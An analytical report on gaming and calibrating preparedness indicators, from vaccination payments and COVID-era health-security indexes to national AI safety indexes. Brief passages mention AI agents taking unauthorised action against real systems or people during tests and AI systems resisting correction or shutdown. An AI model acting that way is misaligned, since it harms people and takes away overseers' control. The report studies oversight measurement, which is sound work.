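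**Using several measures** has weaker support. Star ratings drew on dozens of measures, and trusts still gamed them. One comparison found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care. Adding measures is more likely to help if they cover work people would otherwise neglect. For example, a target for follow-up appointments might have protected the eye patients. But each extra measure adds work for statistical offices, many of which already cannot supply the SDG data.

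**Publishing results without ranks** should reduce gaming by lowering the reward, *b*, but in the model it reduces real effort by the same proportion. Britain offers some evidence of this loss of effort. Unlike England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not publish star ratings, and their reported performance generally did not improve. In March 2003, between 10 and 22 per cent of people on their waiting lists for planned hospital admission had waited more than a year, while England reported almost none. Gaming could explain part of this difference. There is no comparable evidence that removing ranks leads to more honest reporting.

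None of these defences guarantees that the body compiling the figures can resist pressure. Moving the work from an international bank to national statistical offices would not necessarily help. According to the Center for Global Development's report, only 12 of the African Union's 54 members had autonomous statistical offices. In the rest, the office answered to a government ministry.

### Can a gamed indicator still do good?

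A gamed indicator can still be better than none. Even by the survey estimates, 7.4 million additional children received DTP3 in countries that Gavi paid. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* estimated that vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose by 8.2 percentage points in countries eligible for Gavi's support (95 per cent confidence interval 2.5 to 14). It also used household surveys to check that misreporting did not explain its results. The estimate covers all of Gavi's support, so it does not show how much the payments per child achieved.

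Hospital care in England probably also improved. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69 per cent in 2002–03 to 77 per cent in 2004–05. Hospitals could not have produced this rise by altering their records, because the figures came from patients. Even the shift towards primary schools may have been worthwhile. Bisbee and colleagues point out that it allows more children to go on to secondary school, and that some governments might otherwise have spent the money on a narrow elite.

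In the model, the real gain is *b* no matter how easy manipulation is. A funder may therefore accept some false reporting to get useful work done. This argument fails if the neglected work was more valuable than the measured work, or if people rely on the inflated figure to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Relying on an inflated figure is particularly dangerous in AI safety. If a health ministry invents some vaccinations, the children it did vaccinate are still protected. But suppose a regulator will allow a more powerful AI system once a safety score has risen by 12 points. If *b* is 10 and *k* is 4, the reported score rises by 12.5 points but the real one rises by only 10. The regulator then allows the more powerful system too soon, even though the developer has made its existing system safer.

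## Do preparedness scores predict how a country copes with a disaster?

Researchers could expose inflated vaccination figures by sending interviewers to check with families how many children had been vaccinated. A preparedness score is harder to check. If no disaster comes for 20 years, nobody can find out in that time whether the countries with the best-rated laws and plans would cope with one.

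*Calibrating* a score means comparing it with real outcomes, and this takes a lot of them. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 1 per cent a year in well-prepared countries and 2 per cent in badly prepared ones. If researchers followed ten countries of each kind for ten years, they would expect one disaster in the first group and two in the second. But about 40 per cent of the time, the well-prepared group would have at least as many disasters as the other by chance. This would almost never happen if the expected numbers were 100 and 200.

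Unlike most disasters, a pandemic strikes almost every country at once. COVID-19 therefore let researchers compare nearly 200 national results with a preparedness score published only months earlier.

### The Global Health Security Index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security released the Global Health Security (GHS) Index in October 2019. The Economist Intelligence Unit contributed research. The GHS Index is a *composite index*, a single score that combines many indicators. Researchers used public sources to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. They combined the answers into 34 indicators, six categories and an overall score out of 100.

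NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported an average score of 40.2 and warned that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand, which had some of the fewest COVID-19 deaths early in the pandemic, ranked joint 35th.

| Category | United States | New Zealand |
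|---|---|---|
| Preventing outbreaks | 83.1 | 55.0 |
| Detecting and reporting them early | 98.2 | 36.7 |
| Responding rapidly | 79.7 | 58.1 |
| Health system | 73.8 | 45.2 |
| Compliance with international norms | 85.3 | 59.4 |
| Risk environment, such as political stability and infrastructure | 78.2 | 77.2 |
| Overall | 83.5 | 54.0 |

### Early results pointed the wrong way

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared the index scores of 36 OECD members with their pandemic results up to 15 May 2020. They ranked each country on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests, then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The Netherlands came last, although it was third on the index. Countries that ranked higher on the index tended to rank lower on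 performance, with a correlation of −0.41.

The performance ranking was crude. Its data gave New Zealand a recovery rate of 124 per cent, which is impossible, and Britain a rate of 0.45 per cent. Some countries counted people tested, while others counted tests. The virus had also reached some countries weeks before others.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, added a second measure of preparedness, the Joint External Evaluation, which is carried out by visiting experts. Neither score predicted deaths per million by July 2020 once they allowed for other national characteristics. The share of people aged 65 and over did, and each extra percentage point was associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher. The scores also explained little about how quickly countries found their first case, which depended mainly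 on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China. Yet the two scores were closely correlated (0.82). Agreement between indexes is therefore weak evidence that either is right, since both may reward the same paperwork.

Timing explains some of these results. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the major EU countries and the United Kingdom, those with higher scores had higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores were associated with lower death rates (−0.55). *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) found that better-prepared American states also reported more deaths at first, and that higher scores on one of two state indexes were later associated with lower excess mortality.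 Because the pattern also appears within one country, differences between national statistical systems cannot fully explain it.

### Undercounted deaths and older populations

A country that tests widely and certifies causes of death detects a larger share of its COVID-19 deaths, and the same abilities raise its preparedness score. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that countries had reported only 38.7 per cent of COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. The share was 74.6 per cent in the high-income region and 8.8 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa.

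Suppose a rich country loses 1,000 people per million and an African country loses 2,000. At those reporting rates, the rich country would report 746 deaths per million and the African country 176. The rich country's death rate would appear to be more than four times the African country's, when it was actually half.

Age creates a second bias, because high-scoring countries tend to be rich and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old. Researchers can adjust for this by calculating how many people would have died if each age group had died at the rate seen in a reference country. Suppose a country has 9 million people under 65 and 1 million over 65, and the reference rates for these groups are 1 and 10 deaths per 1,000, respectively. The expected number of deaths is 9,000 plus 10,000, or 19,000. If 38,000 people actually died, the country's mortality ratio is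 38,000 divided by 19,000, or 2.

The table shows Ledesma and colleagues' results for 300 days into each country's epidemic, before most people could get a vaccine. The figures are adjusted for national income. A 10 per cent rise in the index score means, for example, a rise from 50 to 55.

| Measure of deaths | Difference in death rate for a 10% higher score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
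| Reported deaths | 9% higher | 2% lower to 22% higher |
| Corrected for undercounting | 1% lower | 11% lower to 10% higher |
| Corrected for undercounting and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

The apparent harm from being prepared disappears after the first correction, and a modest benefit appears after the second.

### How solid is the protective effect?

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) is a similar analysis of 183 countries that uses excess deaths, the number above what would be normal without a pandemic. The correlation between scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 afterwards. With income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, against a global average of 1.79. Some of the researchers worked for NTI, which co-produces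 the index.

The researchers found this association using estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre, but not when they used estimates from WHO or *The Economist*. They argue that the latter two rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which would bring back the undercounting. But IHME also has to model deaths in countries without good records, partly from other national characteristics. Some of the association could therefore come from the model, much as WHO's model builds in a link between skilled birth attendance and maternal deaths.

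Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) also used IHME's data in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections per person or deaths per infection across 177 countries. They adjusted for more factors, including altitude, obesity and smoking. Countries where people trusted one another and the government, and where corruption was lower, had fewer infections.

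*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of the modelling by studying only the 59 countries with complete monthly death counts and an index score. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. When the researchers looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. They conclude that the score mainly reflects general state capacity. However, a modest effect is harder to detect in smaller groups, and few poor countries had good enough records to be included.

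The category results also suggest that state capacity matters. In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, the risk environment had the strongest correlation with deaths, and it was the only category whose correlation held with all three sets of estimates. This category includes government effectiveness and inequality, which health ministries do not control. It is also the only category in which New Zealand nearly matched the United States.

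A preparedness score can predict how well a country copes with a disaster without being a good target for policy. If capable governments tend to both write emergency plans and save lives, the plans will predict survival even if they contribute little to it. A less capable government that copies the plans will raise its score without gaining the same protection.

The United States, by contrast, had capacity but did not use it well. Its age-adjusted mortality ratio was the 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues blame rules that delayed diagnostic testing, conflicting state policies and mixed messages to the public. NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* responded that people had misread the country's score, since the index's main finding was that every country had serious gaps.

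*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) also defends the indexes, partly because most of the critical studies used simple counts of cases and deaths at a fixed date. That is a fair criticism of the early studies, but it does not show that the scores predict outcomes. The evidence is consistent with a modest protective effect, but also with no effect beyond that of wealth and competent government.

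### Self-assessment and visiting experts

Governments also score themselves under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that requires every member to report each year on its capacity to handle health emergencies. WHO uses these self-assessments for SDG indicator 3.d.1. Since 2016, governments have been able to invite a Joint External Evaluation, in which foreign and domestic experts score similar capacities.

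*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 pairs of assessments from 93 countries. Each pair consisted of a government's assessment of itself and an assessment by experts from the same year. On a scale of 0 to 100, governments rated themselves 13 points higher on average than the experts did.

| Period | Average excess of self-score over expert score | Expert evaluations |
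|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 20 points | 52 |
| 2018–20 | 8 points | 31 |
| 2022–23 | 6 points | 22 |

The gap between officials' scores and the experts' probably had causes besides officials' wish to look good. The researchers, who work for WHO, suggest that officials may have given credit for having a capacity, while the experts wanted evidence that it worked. Early versions of the two questionnaires also differed in scope. The gap narrowed as WHO aligned the indicators and described each level more precisely, so better definitions probably made self-assessment more reliable.

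In the most recent figures, from 2022–23, the two scores no longer differed significantly on 25 of 28 matched indicators, but with only 22 evaluations, real differences could go undetected. Evaluations are also voluntary, and the governments with the most to hide may never request one. The two scores disagreed most in the middle of the scale, where many governments would be deciding what to fix next.

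Evaluation by outside experts can correct an inflated score, but it does not necessarily make the score a good predictor. In the 2020 and 2022 studies, the expert evaluations predicted COVID-19 outcomes no better than the GHS Index did. In the 2024 analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, a 10 per cent higher expert score was associated with a 15 per cent lower death rate after the corrections, compared with a 10 per cent lower rate for the GHS Index. However, the expert-score result covered only countries that had agreed to an evaluation, and it used the same modelled deaths.

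WHO also uses simulation exercises and reviews of real emergencies to test how a capacity functions. *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security* distinguishes these from the scores, which help to establish that the capacity exists. An exercise might reveal that a laboratory cannot reach the ministry at a weekend, which a list of laboratories would not show. The GHS Index's indicator for exercising response plans had no clear link with deaths, so merely recording that exercises took place may add little.

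### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how governments oversee aviation since 1999. Its auditors work through several hundred "protocol questions", such as whether the aviation authority has enough qualified inspectors. They ask for evidence and mark each answer as satisfactory or not, leaving out questions that do not apply. The result is a percentage:

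Effective implementation = (satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions) × 100

If 50 of 800 questions do not apply to a country and 600 of the other 750 answers are satisfactory, the country scores 80 per cent. Each question counts equally, so a missing manual can lower the score as much as a missing inspection programme. ICAO deals with this partly by publishing the most urgent failings separately, as "significant safety concerns". A framework for AI safety could do the same, so that a high overall score does not hide a dangerous gap.

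ICAO has reported that countries with higher scores tend to have lower accident rates. Better oversight may not explain the difference, because high-scoring countries also tend to be richer, with newer aircraft and better airports. Accidents are also too rare to test most countries' scores individually. A country with 50,000 flights a year and a true risk of two accidents per million flights has a 61 per cent chance of going five years without an accident. If its flights were twice as dangerous, the chance would still be 37 per cent.

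Weak oversight in one country may also cause harm in another. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator, which has done well in ICAO audits, had approved the design after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. A study that matched each country's score with the accidents on its territory would count these crashes against Indonesia and Ethiopia. AI has the same problem, because people everywhere use models trained in a few countries.

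Aviation has many smaller warning events. ICAO's list of safety indicators includes aircraft flying too close together, alerts that a plane is too near the ground, and abandoned landings. These are common enough to show within a year or two whether safety is improving, but only if they are precursors of real accidents and countries record them consistently. If recording is inconsistent, the countries that record most diligently will look the most dangerous, as they did early in the pandemic.

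### What AI safety has and lacks

No international body audits how governments oversee AI developers. AI safety institutes have tested some models, usually with the developer's agreement, but these tests don't measure a government's ability to control the models. AI readiness indexes rely heavily on published laws and strategies, the kind of evidence that was least useful to researchers studying the pandemic. An auditor modelled on ICAO's would instead ask a regulator to prove that it can obtain a developer's test results and has staff who understand them.

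Exercises would be easier to start. In 2024 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, rehearsed its response to AI security incidents with companies and other governments' officials. Countries have no common scenario or scoring method for these exercises, so the results cannot yet be compared. One useful measure would be how long a government takes to reach the right people at a developer and get a dangerous system switched off.

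Evidence of use, such as investigations and penalties, is scarcer because most AI laws are new. It is also hard to interpret, because a country with few investigations might have either a passive regulator or careful developers. Somebody would have to examine the cases to tell which.

AI incidents are frequent enough to calibrate some scores, at least for harms such as fraud, although the counts depend on who reports them. It is doubtful that this would reveal much about catastrophes. The GHS Index passed a similar test on data from before COVID-19. PHCC, a public health group in New Zealand, found that the share of deaths from communicable diseases was 4.8 per cent lower for each 10-point rise in the score. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) notes similar earlier findings for the expert evaluations. Yet some high-scoring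 countries handled the pandemic badly.

Preparedness scores may predict outcomes even less well for AI. A pandemic resembles an ordinary outbreak, and many of the same laboratories and hospitals deal with both. But catching fraudsters who use AI takes different skills from stopping an AI system that resists correction. The scores also can't be checked against a past loss-of-control catastrophe, because none has happened, so a high score would be a poor reason for a government to let developers take greater risks.

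## What do existing indexes of national AI safety measure?

Several organisations already score countries on AI safety, or on AI governance more broadly. They rely mostly on preparedness indicators, such as whether a country has an AI law, an AI safety institute or a channel for reporting incidents. None of their indexes measures whether AI systems are safe. The indexes are still worth studying, because their makers have already made decisions that the designers of a global framework would face, such as whether a draft law counts as a law, and got some of them badly wrong.

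### Twenty-four countries and 130 questions

The most detailed assessment is in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which the World Internet Conference (WIC) published in November 2026. WIC is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual Chinese internet conference. Two researchers from Beijing and one from the University of Cambridge lead its AI safety programme. The programme assessed 13 high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer countries.

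The assessment has six dimensions, such as "verification and compliance", which are divided into 22 secondary indicators. Researchers use public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions under these indicators. They use the answers to place each country in one of five WIC tiers, from S (the best) to D, on each indicator. They do not combine the tiers into a national score or ranking.

The first secondary indicator, on laws, policies and ethical rules, has ten questions. Six ask about rules:

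- a general AI law in force
- binding duties for general-purpose or generative models
- an AI law that is not yet in force, is still before the legislature or imposes no duties
- AI rules made by a state or province
- binding AI rules for one sector
- legal rules on AI-generated content

Two more cover a national AI strategy and an ethics code. The last two cover whether a regulator has made a decision on a specific AI product, such as imposing a penalty, or has at least opened an investigation. Researchers start with the conditions for WIC tier S and work down the tiers until the country meets one set of conditions.

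| WIC tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A general AI law, duties for general-purpose or generative models, rules on AI-generated content, a strategy, an ethics code and a decision on a specific product |
| A | At least one of the six kinds of rule, and a decision or investigation |
| B | At least one of the six kinds of rule |
| C | A strategy and an ethics code |
| D | None of the above combinations |

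Suppose country X has only an AI bill before parliament, but its data-protection authority has fined one chatbot provider. The bill counts as a rule and the fine counts as a decision, so X is in WIC tier A. Country Y has a general AI law, duties for general-purpose models, rules on AI-generated content, a strategy and an ethics code, but its regulators have not yet acted against any product, so it misses tiers S and A and is in tier B. Country Z has a strategy but no ethics code or rules, so it is in tier D.

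WIC describes countries in its tiers S and A as having "relatively stable arrangements". That description applies to X but not Y, even though X's bill might never pass. Asking for evidence of enforcement is a sensible way to avoid crediting laws that exist only on paper, but it works less well if a bill can count as a law. It would be better to require a law in force for tier A and to report enforcement separately.

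### Why standards score higher than deployment controls

Countries did best on writing standards and worst on controlling how companies deploy AI. The table compares five of the 22 indicators.

| Indicator | Share of countries in WIC tier S or A | Minimum for WIC tier A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting | About two-thirds | A national AI standard, participating membership of the international committee on AI standards, and one supporting arrangement such as a published plan |
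| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half | One rule or bill, and one decision or investigation |
| Adversarial testing and system-level evaluation | Under 40% | Published results of both kinds of test, or system-level results with official guidance and a pre-release review procedure |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and published records of specific incidents |
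| Deployment controls | About a fifth | Approval or risk-reduction rules, a way to suspend systems, and an actual suspension, withdrawal or restriction since 2024 |

The rules account for part of the gap between the first and last rows. A country can satisfy the first condition on standards by adopting an international standard unchanged. It can reach WIC tier A on deployment controls only if its regulator has suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system in the past few years. A country can therefore miss tier A because its regulator is passive or because its developers gave the regulator no reason to act.

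The result on incident reporting is easier to interpret. AI incidents are common enough that a working reporting system would soon have some to publish, so a country that has published none probably lacks such a system.

Some questions also credit a country for what its companies do. For example, researchers can use a developer's own documents to show that someone in the country has published adversarial tests of a particular model. Countries that host developers therefore have more ways to score well, whatever their governments do.

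WIC warns that "No" means only that researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. But the tiers treat missing evidence the same as a missing law, which hurts governments that publish little. The programme also chose countries partly because public information about them was available, so the shares in the table probably overstate how well prepared the rest of the world is.

Without national totals, governments have less reason to target the indicators that are easiest to improve. But critics also have no overall grade to quote, and 22 separate letter grades are hard to fit in a headline.

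### An index that penalises reported incidents

Yi Zeng, one of the leaders of the WIC programme, also directs the Beijing institutes that produced the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which scores 40 countries out of 100. The United States came first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Saudi Arabia, whose media publicised its 11th place, scored 43.9, and Peru came last with 15.8. Only about 12 points separate the bottom 28 countries, so a small fault in the method can move a country many places.

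The index has six pillars: the governance environment, national institutions, laws and policies, research, international participation, and planning for existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Recorded AI incidents lower a country's score for governance environment. The incident data come from an OECD monitor that searches news reports.

To put incidents on a scale of 0 to 100, the institutes use a method from their broader index of AI governance, which Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, explain in detail. In its simplest form, the method compares a country's figure with the average for all countries:

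Scaled figure = 50 + 25 × (country's figure − average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely countries' figures are spread. AGILE sets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 100 to 100, and uses extra steps to spread out scores that are bunched together. It subtracts the scaled figure for incidents from 100 so that countries with more incidents score lower.

Suppose the average country has 40 recorded incidents and the standard deviation is 20. A country with 40 incidents gets a scaled figure of 50 and therefore 50 points. The government then makes companies disclose their incidents, newspapers cover them, and the recorded number rises to 60. The scaled figure rises to 75 and the country gets only 25 points, although no more people were harmed.

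The effect on the total score is smaller, because incidents make up half of one of the six pillars. If all the parts count equally, as they do in AGILE, the country loses 25 ÷ 2 ÷ 6, or about 2.1 points. In the 2025 results, that would have moved the country in 20th place down to about 25th, but it would have kept its rank if its government had hidden the incidents.

The index presents this pillar as a measure of the pressure a country faces, and more incidents may well mean more pressure. But the index then adds this measure to a readiness score, which should rise when a country sets up a new reporting system. The 2026 WIC assessment handles this better by crediting countries for the reporting system and leaving the number of incidents out of their results.

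### Signatures, a police unit and a pillar of zeros

The pillar on international participation counts ten activities. They include the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, and two documents on military AI. The United States gets credit for all ten. A country earns credit for signing a declaration whether or not its government acts on it.

A country's participation score can rise because a professor signed a statement, even if its government did nothing. Ten countries, including Russia, Sweden and South Africa, have only one mark each, for the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning from 2023 that individual researchers and public figures signed.

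The *Global Index for AI Safety* makes a more serious error in its pillar on national institutions, where it lists Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security alongside the British and Japanese AI safety institutes. Argentina's security ministry set up the unit in 2024 to use AI in policing. Its planned work included predicting crimes from past data, monitoring social media and running facial recognition on security-camera footage. The index's only source for the unit is a government notice about new tools against cybercrime. The Spanish word *seguridad* can mean either safety or security, which may explain the mistake.

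The error probably had a large effect on Argentina's rank. The country came 13th, ahead of Italy, India and Switzerland, although it took part in none of the ten international activities.

The sixth pillar covers planning for existential risks. A government's own planning is worth 60 per cent of the pillar, but the index found no government with a strategy for these risks, so none earned those points. The other 40 per cent comes from the grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, gave six AI developers (four American, one British and one Chinese) in 2024. The best grade was Anthropic's D+, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also gave no developer higher than a D+ for existential safety.

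The other 37 countries had no graded company, so a country could score higher by hosting a developer with a poor grade than by hosting no frontier developer. The zero that every government received might still be a useful baseline, provided later editions define what a strategy must contain.

### Commitments are more common than implementation

Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), at the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, examine more directly whether governments do what they promise. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* covers 135 countries. Local researchers collected more than 68,000 pieces of data for it, covering November 2023 to September 2025.

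The average country scored about 35 out of 100. Some 126 governments had committed to responsible AI, but there was evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of cases with an active framework, and in 45 per cent of such cases in developing countries. Each case is one country's framework on one topic, so a government might have acted on children's rights but not on labour protection.

Even the 55 per cent may be too high, because advisory groups and public awareness campaigns can count as implementation, as budgets, audits and independent oversight bodies do. But researchers could also miss work that a government never publicised.

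The index covers much more than AI safety. It has five equally weighted dimensions, one of which is "trust and safety". Within each dimension, AI policy is worth 60 per cent, and "safety and security" is one of four policy indicators under trust and safety. That indicator therefore contributes 3 per cent of a country's score before penalties (a quarter of 60 per cent of one fifth). The low-carbon share of a country's electricity counts for roughly as much. These weights make sense in an index based on human rights and sustainability, but a government could score well overall while doing almost nothing about dangerous AI models.

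Adams and colleagues also reduce a country's score if they find credible evidence that its government uses AI in unacceptable ways, such as mass biometric surveillance or social scoring. They found such evidence in 35 countries. One category of misuse multiplies the score by 0.96, two by 0.93, three by 0.91, and four or more by 0.90. China's five dimension scores average 48.4, and the maximum penalty reduces this to 43.6. A government that already misuses AI in three ways loses only about 1 per cent of its score by adding a fourth, compared with 4 per cent for the first.

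This penalty has a milder form of the fault in the incident scores, because researchers can document misuse more easily where journalists and courts can expose it. The United States and the United Kingdom each lost 7 per cent, while some secretive governments may have escaped it. Argentina lost nothing, although the index treats predictive policing as unacceptable. The Argentine police unit that the other index counted as a safety institution did not trigger the penalty.

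Simple counts can also mislead because many provisions are not in binding law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the paper's definition. It examines provisions on assessing risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law.

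Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI in these jurisdictions have the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. An index that awarded points for each policy and institute would show widespread progress without measuring whether they had legal force. Schwab and colleagues also recorded confirmed absences as findings, with help from people who knew the jurisdictions. This takes more work than a web search, but it distinguishes laws that don't exist from laws the researchers failed to find.

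### How a small change in weights reverses the order

A composite index has to put unlike figures on a common scale before combining them, and the choice of scale can matter a great deal. By the count in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, researchers in China had published 9,521 papers on AI safety, compared with 1,772 in the United Kingdom and 604 in Japan. One common method, min–max scaling, gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, and places the others in proportion:

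Scaled score = (country's figure − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) × 100

If the lowest country had no papers, min–max scaling would give the United Kingdom 19 points and Japan 6. Ranking the 40 countries by number of papers and spacing the ranks evenly from 100 down to 0 would give the United Kingdom, in fourth place, 92 points and Japan, in twelfth, 72. Only min–max scaling preserves the size of China's lead, and neither method measures the quality of the papers.

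The next step is to choose weights. The Global Index on Responsible AI gives 60 per cent of the weight to AI policy, 10 per cent to the work of civil society and 30 per cent to "enabling conditions", such as the rule of law and cybersecurity. With these weights, Nigeria ranks 38th, just ahead of New Zealand, and neither country has a penalty for misuse.

| | AI policy | Civil society | Enabling conditions | Score at 60/10/30 | Score at 50/10/40 |
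|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 51.18 | 26.94 | 41.76 | 45.93 | 44.99 |
| New Zealand | 29.94 | 25.05 | 84.48 | 45.81 | 51.27 |

Nigeria's published score is 45.93 (0.6 × 51.18 + 0.1 × 26.94 + 0.3 × 41.76). Moving one percentage point of weight from policy to enabling conditions is enough to put New Zealand ahead of Nigeria, and moving ten puts it more than six points ahead.

Choosing the right weights takes more than statistics. Nigeria has written more AI policy, while New Zealand has stronger general institutions. The pandemic studies suggest that general state capacity may predict results better than plans do, which would favour New Zealand. But a government cannot quickly improve the rule of law, so an index weighted mostly towards it would offer little guidance on what to do about AI.

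Averaging also hides weaknesses. A country with 90 points for laws and 10 for enforcement has an ordinary average of 50. Its geometric average, the square root of 90 × 10, is only 30. A geometric average therefore limits how much a country can make up for weak enforcement by passing more laws.

*Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams et al., 2026) recalculates the index's ranking with other scales, weights and averages. Norway stayed first throughout the reported range. China, ranked 42nd, could have placed anywhere from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, ranked 77th, anywhere from 48th to 79th. These ranges leave out geometric averages, which changed the ranks most, so the true uncertainty is greater. Publishing the test was good practice because it lets readers see which differences in rank are meaningful.

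An index can also build this uncertainty into its results. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) does this with data from the Global AI Index, a ranking of 62 countries by AI capacity from the British news company Tortoise Media. The paper draws many sets of weights at random and calculates how likely each country is to finish in each position. It also finds that some of the index's measures overlap, so a simple weighted sum counts the same strength twice. National AI safety indexes probably have this problem too, since a country that sets up a safety institute is also likely to sign declarations and join international tests.

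### Who makes the indexes, and who comes first

Two broader indexes often come up in discussions of AI safety, although neither is mainly about it. The AGILE Index 2025 covers the same number of countries as the Global Index for AI Safety and has 43 indicators. A quarter of its score is for AI development, including research, infrastructure and industry, so a country can improve its governance score by building more AI. Zeng and colleagues ranked China first and the United States second. They say the United States lost its lead mainly because it moved towards lighter regulation, for example by repealing a presidential order on AI safety.

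The Government AI Readiness Index 2025, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled for the British consultancy Oxford Insights, scores 195 countries on 69 indicators. Earlier editions measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services, but this one measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". China rose from 23rd to 8th in this edition. Because the measure changed, the rise does not show how much China itself improved. Iida and colleagues think its true position is higher still, because outsiders have limited access to information about Chinese government projects.

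| Index | Made in | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index 2025 | China | 2nd | 1st |
| Global Index for AI Safety (2025) | China | 1st | 3rd |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | United Kingdom | 1st | 8th |
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | South Africa | 27th | 42nd |

A country's rank seems to depend more on how an index defines good governance than on national bias. China and the United States both do well in indexes that reward research and industry, and much worse in those that emphasise human rights. Chinese indexes do not always put China first. Zeng's institutes ranked it first in one index and third in another, and a further Chinese index, described in China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), put the United States first.

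Governments could still question whether the indexes' makers are independent. China's national science programme and Beijing's city government paid for AGILE. The Canadian and British governments provided most of the money for the Global Index on Responsible AI, and the Inter-American Development Bank also contributed. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, which develop AI models, contributed to the WIC report. Oxford Insights has helped many governments with their AI plans, which creates a conflict of interest like the one the World Bank had with Doing Business.

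There is no evidence that any of these interests changed a score. The safest protection is to publish enough for a critic to check the result. Adams and colleagues have released their survey data and scoring code, and WIC has published its tier rules in full.

### Testing is not the same as passing

The Global Index on Responsible AI states that it does not assess individual AI systems or the conduct of technology companies. Parts of the other indexes are more closely related to safety but do not measure it. The number of AI incidents in the news depends on how many people use AI and how closely journalists cover it. The company grades in the Global Index for AI Safety cover developers' strategies for existential risk and affect the scores of only three countries.

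WIC's questions about testing are the closest to a direct measure, but they cover only whether anyone has published results. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported 19 events in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests. Schwab and colleagues cite this as evidence of the risks that general-purpose models carry. Under WIC's rules, publishing such a report helps the United Kingdom on system-level evaluation as much as publishing a report of no dangerous behaviour would.

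Rewarding publication is reasonable in a measure of preparedness, because a country that lost points for bad results would have a reason to stop testing. But a country could then move from WIC tier D to WIC tier S while the models its people use become more dangerous. Detecting that change would require tracking the test results.

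## What data exist on whether AI systems are becoming safer?

Nobody publishes a statistic for AI safety comparable to the maternal mortality ratio. Judging whether AI systems are becoming safer requires combining four kinds of evidence, which sometimes conflict: counts of incidents, tests by government institutes, grades for companies, and figures on the effort going into safety research.

### Incident counts from the news

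The OECD's monitor counts hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm, as well as AI incidents. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how it turns news reports into counts:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. About 1,000 events a day involve AI.
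2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models classify the individual articles. If most of the articles about an "incident" describe only a hazard, the monitor relabels it.
4. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file and merges any that match.

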